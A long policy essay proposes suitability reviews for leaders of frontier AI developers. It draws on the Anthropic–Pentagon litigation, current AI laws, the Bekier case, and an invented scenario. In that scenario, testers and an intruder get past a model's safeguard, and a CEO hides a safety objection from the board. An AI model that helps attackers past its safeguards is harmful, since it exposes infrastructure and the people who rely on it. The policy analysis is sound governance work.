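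On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to force it to provide its models without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon completed the paperwork on 3 March.

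Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said the company wanted to approve operational decisions and had become increasingly hostile in the press. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues more generally that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to both become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

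Anthropic gave technical reasons for its refusal. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. Anthropic also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

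Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining concern was distrust of the company, much of which officials had based on Anthropic's public criticism. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

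The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1. The first law covers sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The second covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this did not require a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions but considered only what the company did, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

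The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic because the company refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

Both courts considered the Pentagon's continued dealings with Anthropic after the company's leaders had publicly called for limits on AI. The appeals court took this as a sign that officials did not mind the advocacy, but Lin drew the opposite conclusion. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal, which is odd if officials suspected sabotage. Two courts disagreed about what the same negotiations showed, so a panel assessing a chief executive's motives would probably struggle too.

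Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to take part in something is conduct, so a government that punishes the refusal is not automatically punishing speech. But Trump had called Anthropic "woke", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The post treats these remarks as close to an admission that officials also objected to what the company expressed.

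The refusal may not fully explain the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that it had called a threat when they came from Anthropic. But the wording may differ in ways that matter to the military, and Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

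For now, the two rulings permanently block one designation of Anthropic and leave the restrictions under the other in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

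Congress may also change the law. A defence bill under discussion in July would have barred the government from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

The dispute has already given AI leaders reasons to keep quiet. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI when it urged the full court to let the ruling stand. A leader who warns of a danger to satisfy a safety regulator could therefore see another part of the government use the warning against the company. In a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials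 similarly argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a label.

A suitability review might face stricter limits than the Pentagon did. Lin explained that courts give the government more leeway to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it uses its power over the public. A regulator deciding who may run a private company would be using that power.

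### Asking for reasons without scoring the answer

A supporter of these reviews could reasonably reply that reviewers have to ask about opinions, because they can't tell whether a leader has noticed a hazard, or estimated it carefully, without asking what the leader thinks and why. If the law banned all such questions, reviewers would be left with career histories and past misconduct, which reveal little about how someone handles a new danger.

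As a compromise, reviewers could question a leader's views to examine the reasoning and compare it with the leader's conduct, without scoring the conclusion the leader reaches.

Suppose one chief executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. A reviewer asks each what the best argument against their estimate is, what evidence would change the estimate, and how it affected their last release. The first can't answer any of these questions. The second describes several ways a catastrophe could happen, explains which safeguards would prevent them, and names a test result that would raise their estimate tenfold. Under the rule, the second does better, even if the reviewer thinks 0.1 percent is much too low.

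The rule would also have improved the Oppenheimer hearing. In 1949, his committee gave written reasons for its advice and forecast that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The United States tested one after three years. The board could have asked how he reached that forecast and whether his advice followed from it. It could still have counted his lies to security officers against him, but not his lack of enthusiasm for the bomb.

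Musk would have to explain why xAI's safety report was late, but a reviewer could not penalize him for deciding that a pause was unrealistic. Amodei would have to show that Claude's test results supported his claim about autonomous weapons. A reviewer could ask about his essays and interviews but could not hold their criticism of the government against him.

The rule is hard to apply because people tend to find fault with reasoning when they dislike its conclusion. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies of whether it deters murder. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. A regulator could have reviewers with opposing views of AI risk score the same answers separately. If the scores differed according to the reviewers' views, the answers' conclusions would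 still be affecting the result.

Checking for consistency can also reward the wrong leader. Someone who skips expensive tests because they think a catastrophe is almost impossible is being consistent. Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement, and his company received an F for existential safety, so that evidence does not show hypocrisy. A leader who worries more about catastrophe has to do more to be consistent. Reviewers would need to treat a gap between words and conduct as a reason to ask questions, and should not assume that a leader without one is careful.

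A leader who changes their mind may look inconsistent too. If the change came with new evidence and the leader recorded the reason at the time, a reviewer should usually count it in the leader's favour.

The rule needs an exception for plain facts. If a chief executive says a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but the company's own tests show that it can, the reviewer should be able to mark the answer wrong. Officials might try to stretch this exception by declaring a disputed question settled. Limiting the exception to facts in the company's records would make that harder.

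Some alarming leaders would still pass the review. A chief executive could believe the next model has a 1 in 10 chance of killing billions of people, argue carefully for releasing it anyway, and satisfy the rule. Preventing that release would require a legal limit on risk.

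## What form could a review of AI leaders take?

No law appears to require the people who run frontier AI developers to pass a suitability review. Existing rules mostly apply to companies and their models. A few require a company to keep its board informed about safety, and the resulting papers would help a reviewer.

### What do current rules require of leaders?

| Rule | Duties of named people or boards | Evidence for a reviewer |
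|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act puts duties on companies; companies that sign the voluntary code assign responsibility for severe risks, including at board level | Who had the job of overseeing a risk, and what the company told the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Officers and directors must receive employees' anonymous safety warnings every quarter | When a director received a warning, and how the company responded |
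| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Apparently no check on leaders | Reports of serious incidents, due within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Apparently no check on leaders | The company's published account of its safety practices |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An independent board committee oversees safety controls, but only voluntarily | Reports to the committee from staff and outside auditors |

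The EU's code comes closest to describing how leaders should behave. Companies that sign it agree to make someone, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing severe risks, and to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture, according to the code, is that employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The nuclear industry's experience suggests these surveys can be informative if they ask how colleagues and managers behave. But Meta refused to sign the code, and nobody at the AI Office decides whether a particular executive is fit for the job.

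California's quarterly reports are probably more useful for judging individuals. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can raise a concern anonymously, and the company must report it to its officers and directors, except any the employee accuses of wrongdoing. A reviewer could use these reports to establish that a director had received a warning by a certain date. The reports stay inside the company, so the reviewer would need a legal power to demand them.

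A reviewer would also need to ask which documents the staff actually use. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". The reason may be innocent, since California can fine a company for breaking its published framework but not for missing a more ambitious internal goal.

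New York gave oversight of the RAISE Act to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already judges the character and fitness of people who want to run banks in the state. The department could probably learn to review AI leaders, but the act doesn't require it to. Maria Vullo led the department when the NRA accused her of using her powers to punish its speech.

The White House accord is only a page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It makes the board committee responsible for getting any problems fixed. But the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so a chief executive can look for a lenient auditor. None of its four commitments requires the company to send the reports to a government.

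### Would any of the new proposals review people?

Among the main proposals of 2026, only Demis Hassabis's appears to mention checks on individuals. In July he called for a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. AI companies would pay for it, the US government would oversee it, and independent technical experts would make up most of its board, according to TechCentral.

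ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* lists "vetting key personnel" among the practices companies would be encouraged to adopt. It follows internal security in the list, so Hassabis probably means background checks to keep out spies and thieves. The companies would apparently do the vetting themselves, and few employees would be willing to fail their own chief executive.

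Hassabis bases his proposal for the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA requires brokers and their supervisors to pass examinations and disclose past misconduct, and it can bar them from the industry. An AI standards body could review people in the same way, but Hassabis proposes that it test models.

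Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model that outside testers find too dangerous. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. But the proposal has no equivalent of the Department of Transportation's separate check on an airline's managers.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all want outsiders to test models before release, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Unsurprisingly, chief executives would rather have a regulator examine their products than examine them personally.

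Another proposal would put outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would give them "employee-like access", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. They would assess the company's safety work, but they would also see how executives respond to bad news. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit such evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, neither has yet given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

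In frontier AI auditing, which has a similar purpose, an auditor checks a company's safety claims against its private records and systems. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These audits would assess companies, but an auditor who read internal messages would also learn a lot about the people who wrote them.

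In Britain, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November. It recommends a new regulator with power to verify companies' safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The ten weaknesses the committee lists in British law include poor protection for whistleblowers and no duty to report near misses, but none concerns who runs the companies.

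The committee also wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, which would give reviewers the public limit that they now lack.

Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would introduce compulsory safety standards and a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes how a parliamentary committee there has since recommended embedded evaluators. The committee also recommended that regulators be barred from basing penalties on certain information that companies must report about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate for themselves. A review of leaders would need a similar rule so that companies kept reporting their near misses.

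### What an Australian court could reach

Courts can already hold some executives responsible for how they handled a risk. *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) concerned The Star Entertainment Group, an Australian casino company, and Suncity, a business that brought it wealthy gamblers. Star's turnover from Suncity reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, alleged that Star's executives kept dealing with Suncity despite reports of links to crime.

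On 5 March 2026 the Federal Court found that Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had breached his duty of care, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. He had not dealt properly with a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering, and had mismanaged the risks of Suncity's private gaming room. He had also not properly told the board that customers were using Chinese debit cards to gamble, which the card company prohibited. The court also found that Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, had failed to warn the board about Suncity and had played a part in misleading Star's bank about the cards.

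The court fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. It fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years. Both appealed on 14 July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, so a higher court could still change the result.

ASIC lost its case against all seven non-executive directors. It had argued that they should have noticed the gaps in what the executives told them. According to HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance*, Justice Michael Lee saw a tension in blaming executives for hiding information and directors for not finding it. Lawyers differ over how close the directors came to losing. Ashurst, a law firm, stresses that ASIC failed to prove any part of its case against them. LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales law society, describes the result as a narrow escape and reports that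 the judge sharply criticised the directors for asking so few questions.

An AI company's chief executive could face a similar case. Suppose the safety team warns in writing that a model can evade its monitoring, and the chief executive releases the model without telling the board. A court that followed *Bekier* could hold the chief executive liable, but probably not directors who had seen no sign of trouble. If the warning never left the engineering team, as may have happened at OpenAI in May, the court might find nobody liable. A duty to send employees' warnings to directors, like California's, would make it harder for a board to claim it didn't know.

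The judgment gives less guidance on how much risk a leader may accept. Its findings against Bekier mostly concern how he handled warnings, and the court cleared him over his decisions to let Star extend more credit to two gambling businesses, including Suncity. It also accepted that the directors could treat such credit as a commercial decision and assume that managers had checked the customers.

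Star's executives also had long-established rules on money laundering to follow, and they owed their duty of care to the company. A chief executive whose decision enriched the shareholders but endangered everyone else might not have breached that duty. Seah and Marazita, two Australian lawyers, think, however, that courts may expect more care in high-risk industries, which would help a regulator bring a case against an AI executive.

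The case was also slow. ASIC sued in December 2022 over events going back to at least 2019, and the court took more than three years to find anyone liable. But ASIC did not have to wait for Star to collapse before suing. An AI regulator could use the same kind of law after a near miss, while doing so could still affect the next decision.

### Three possible designs

A government that wanted to review AI leaders could build on banking, on cases like Bekier's, or on the Dutch practice of studying how boards work.

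| Design | When the regulator acts | What it can judge best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before appointment | Before a new leader starts | Honesty and past misconduct | Does not cover leaders already in office |
| Named executives answer for taking reasonable steps | After a breach or failure | Ignored or concealed warnings | Needs an accepted standard of what was reasonable |
| Periodic review of how the board decides | Every year or two, and after a near miss | How leaders treat evidence and dissent | Good procedure can produce a bad estimate |

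Requiring approval before appointment would do little at first, because Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg already run their companies or laboratories. If a dozen companies each changed their chief executive every six years, the regulator would review two candidates a year, and most of them would have no record in the job.

It would also give the government a veto over who runs a company. In June the US commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models under export controls, and Anthropic had to disable them worldwide for about two weeks. The R Street Institute, a think tank quoted by TechCentral, warned that officials could use the same tool against any company that became "inconvenient". Political appointees might find a veto over chief executives even more tempting, because they could reject a candidate without finding fault with a model.

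One protection would be to have the regulator assess only a candidate's honesty before approving them. It could reject a candidate who had lied to investigators or punished employees for raising concerns, but it would have to prove the misconduct. Fixed terms for the regulator's own leaders might also help, although US courts have been widening the president's power to dismiss agency heads.

Britain's regime for senior bankers is the obvious model for making named executives answerable for their decisions. Each AI company would have to identify who decides on releases, who is responsible for security and who passes warnings to the board. This would be useful even if the regulator never punished anyone, since outsiders usually could not tell who had made the important decisions in 2026. Punishing someone would be harder until developers agree how much testing is enough. The FSA had a similar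 problem when it investigated the takeover of ABN AMRO, because there was no agreed standard for how much due diligence a bank should do.

A periodic review has the best chance of examining safety judgment because reviewers would look at real decisions, including ones that turned out well. They could start with current leaders, without waiting for a disaster or a broken rule. Outside experts would still have to check the leaders' risk estimates.

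These designs can be combined. Reviewers would rely mainly on the periodic review and use the named responsibilities to identify whom to question. New appointees would also be checked for honesty.

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would let China catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The China argument is weaker against a review of leaders than against a pause, because no training run or release would have to wait for the review. A few executives would spend some days in interviews, and their staff would spend longer collecting documents.

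Foreign leaders would be harder to review, because an American regulator can't make the head of DeepSeek attend an interview. It could bar a company from selling its models in the United States until its leaders cooperated, much as Hassabis would eventually require every frontier model to pass the tests he proposes before release there. But this would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model for anyone to download.

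Congress is unlikely to create such a review soon. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports might attract that much support, and both would provide evidence for a later review. Britain and Australia may act sooner, since politicians in both countries are already planning AI regulators.

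### One chief executive's review

Suppose a country has introduced periodic reviews, and a chief executive called E runs a frontier AI developer there. Her next review is a year away when an electricity company catches an intruder in its control system. The intruder had used E's newest model, after getting past a safeguard that should have stopped the model from helping. Nobody loses power. All the details and numbers in this example are invented.

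The regulator published in advance the full list of events that trigger an early review. The list includes a near miss discovered by an outsider, a credible complaint from an employee, and a broken safety commitment, but not a speech that displeased a minister.

The regulator appoints an engineer, a lawyer and a former accident investigator to the panel. The engineer is hard to find, because most people who can interpret the tests have worked for an AI company or hope to. The engineer must sell any shares in AI companies, can't review a former employer and can't work for E's company for two years afterwards. These rules will put off some good candidates, so the regulator has to pay well. The money comes from a levy that the law imposes on all developers, so no company can cut the budget after a critical review.

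The panel asks E's company for the same documents it would request from any developer:

- the release decisions of the past two years, with the risk estimates and limits recorded at the time
- test results, including every change to a test or a pass mark
- the incident log and employees' safety warnings
- papers and minutes of the board's safety committee

The panel chooses which decision to examine, so the company can't offer its best one. The panel picks the release of the model that helped the intruder.

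Amodei acknowledges the general objection that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. E's engineers know far more about the model than the panel does, but the panel doesn't have to repeat their work. It looks for points where the engineers disagreed with the executives, or where a number changed shortly before a deadline. An embedded evaluator can tell the panel which records exist, and an outside laboratory can repeat a disputed test.

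The panel finds this sequence of events in the company's records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Testers get past the safeguard in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6 percent; the company's limit is 2 percent |
| 5 March | A rival releases a similar model |
| 6 March | A manager proposes leaving out the 80 attempts that took longer than a day |
| 7 March | The head of safety objects in an email to E |
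| 9 March | The company recalculates the result as 1 success in 120 attempts, or 0.8 percent; E approves the slides for the board committee |
| 10 March | The committee sees only the 0.8 percent figure and agrees to the release |

The safeguard did not improve between 2 March and 9 March. Testers had succeeded in 11, or almost 14 percent, of the 80 attempts that the company left out. Silicon Valley Bank's managers had likewise reduced a measured risk by changing an assumption.

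The panel then interviews E. It starts with the questions it asks every chief executive, such as when they last delayed a release and what the company lost as a result. Next it asks her to give the best argument against leaving out the long attempts and to say what result would have made her postpone the launch.

E reasonably argues in her defence that anyone able to spend more than a day on an attack could probably have managed without the model. The panel looks for evidence that anyone at the company made this argument before the rival's release and finds none. That makes the argument look convenient but doesn't prove it wrong. The intruder at the electricity company spent two days getting past the safeguard, but E could not have known this in March, so the panel doesn't count it against her.

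E could still have told the committee about the change. Her emails show that she received the objection on 7 March and approved the slides two days later. The slides mentioned neither the objection nor the original 6 percent. When the panel asks why, she says she assumed the head of safety had already spoken to the directors. He had not, and nothing in the records suggests that she checked.

The panel also asks E how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Two advisers with opposing views of AI risk separately assess her reasoning, but neither scores the probability she gives.

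### What must the panel prove?

The panel can impose conditions on E's work only if the regulator shows that a specific failure more likely than not occurred. It can remove her only if the regulator provides clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard that American courts use when someone may lose something important. If the company can't produce a record that it had to keep, the panel may assume that the record would have hurt E's case. Otherwise, leaders would have a reason to write nothing down.

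A low interview score alone would not justify either outcome, because even a fairly accurate test can fail a larger number of careful leaders than careless ones. A review can more easily establish what she knew on 9 March than what kind of person she is.

The panel concludes that E knew about a serious objection and let the committee decide without knowing about it. This resembles the findings against Bekier and Martin. The panel makes no finding on whether 2 percent was a sensible limit or whether the company was right to leave out the long attempts. It refers the second question to the regulator's technical staff, who can retest the safeguard and restrict the model if necessary. A dangerous model must be withdrawn without waiting for a panel to finish judging the person who released it.

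### Conditions, and a founder who controls the votes

E keeps her job, on three conditions. For the next 18 months she may not approve changes to a safety test within 30 days of a release. The head of safety must be able to send objections directly to the board committee. An outside laboratory must confirm the results of any test the company changes. The panel will review another release after a year to see whether the conditions are working.

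These conditions, like the limit on ValuJet's fleet, would work even if E had learned nothing. The panel would propose removing her only if she had lied to it, punished the head of safety or broken the conditions.

Suppose E also founded the company and controls most of the shareholder votes. She could dismiss any director who used the new arrangements against her. If the regulator removed her as chief executive, she could choose an obedient successor and keep making the decisions.

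EU banking rules offer a partial answer, since anyone who wants to acquire 10 percent or more of a bank must satisfy the supervisor about their reputation and finances. An AI regulator could likewise apply its conditions to whoever controls the company, and require E to get its consent before removing a member of the safety committee. If she ignored these requirements, the regulator could fine the company or block its next release. A founder could still pressure people without leaving a record, so the panel would need to talk to the directors and safety staff without E present.

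The regulator publishes the finding and the conditions. If the panel had found nothing wrong, it would have announced only which decision it had examined, so that E could not present the result as a general pass.

### The appeal

E has 28 days to appeal to a tribunal of one judge and two technical experts. Neither the regulator nor the company chooses them. E can see all the evidence against her except the names of junior employees who raised concerns, and the tribunal can question those employees in private. Oppenheimer and Anthropic both lacked such protections. These protections will make E's appeal take longer, but the result will be easier to defend.

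The conditions remain in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends them, since the company may release another model before the tribunal decides.

E's best argument is that she approved the slides in a hurry and didn't notice what they left out. If the tribunal believes her, it can cancel the restriction on her powers and the finding that she knowingly let the committee decide without the objection. It can still uphold the other two conditions, because the directors approved the release without seeing the 6 percent result, whoever was to blame.
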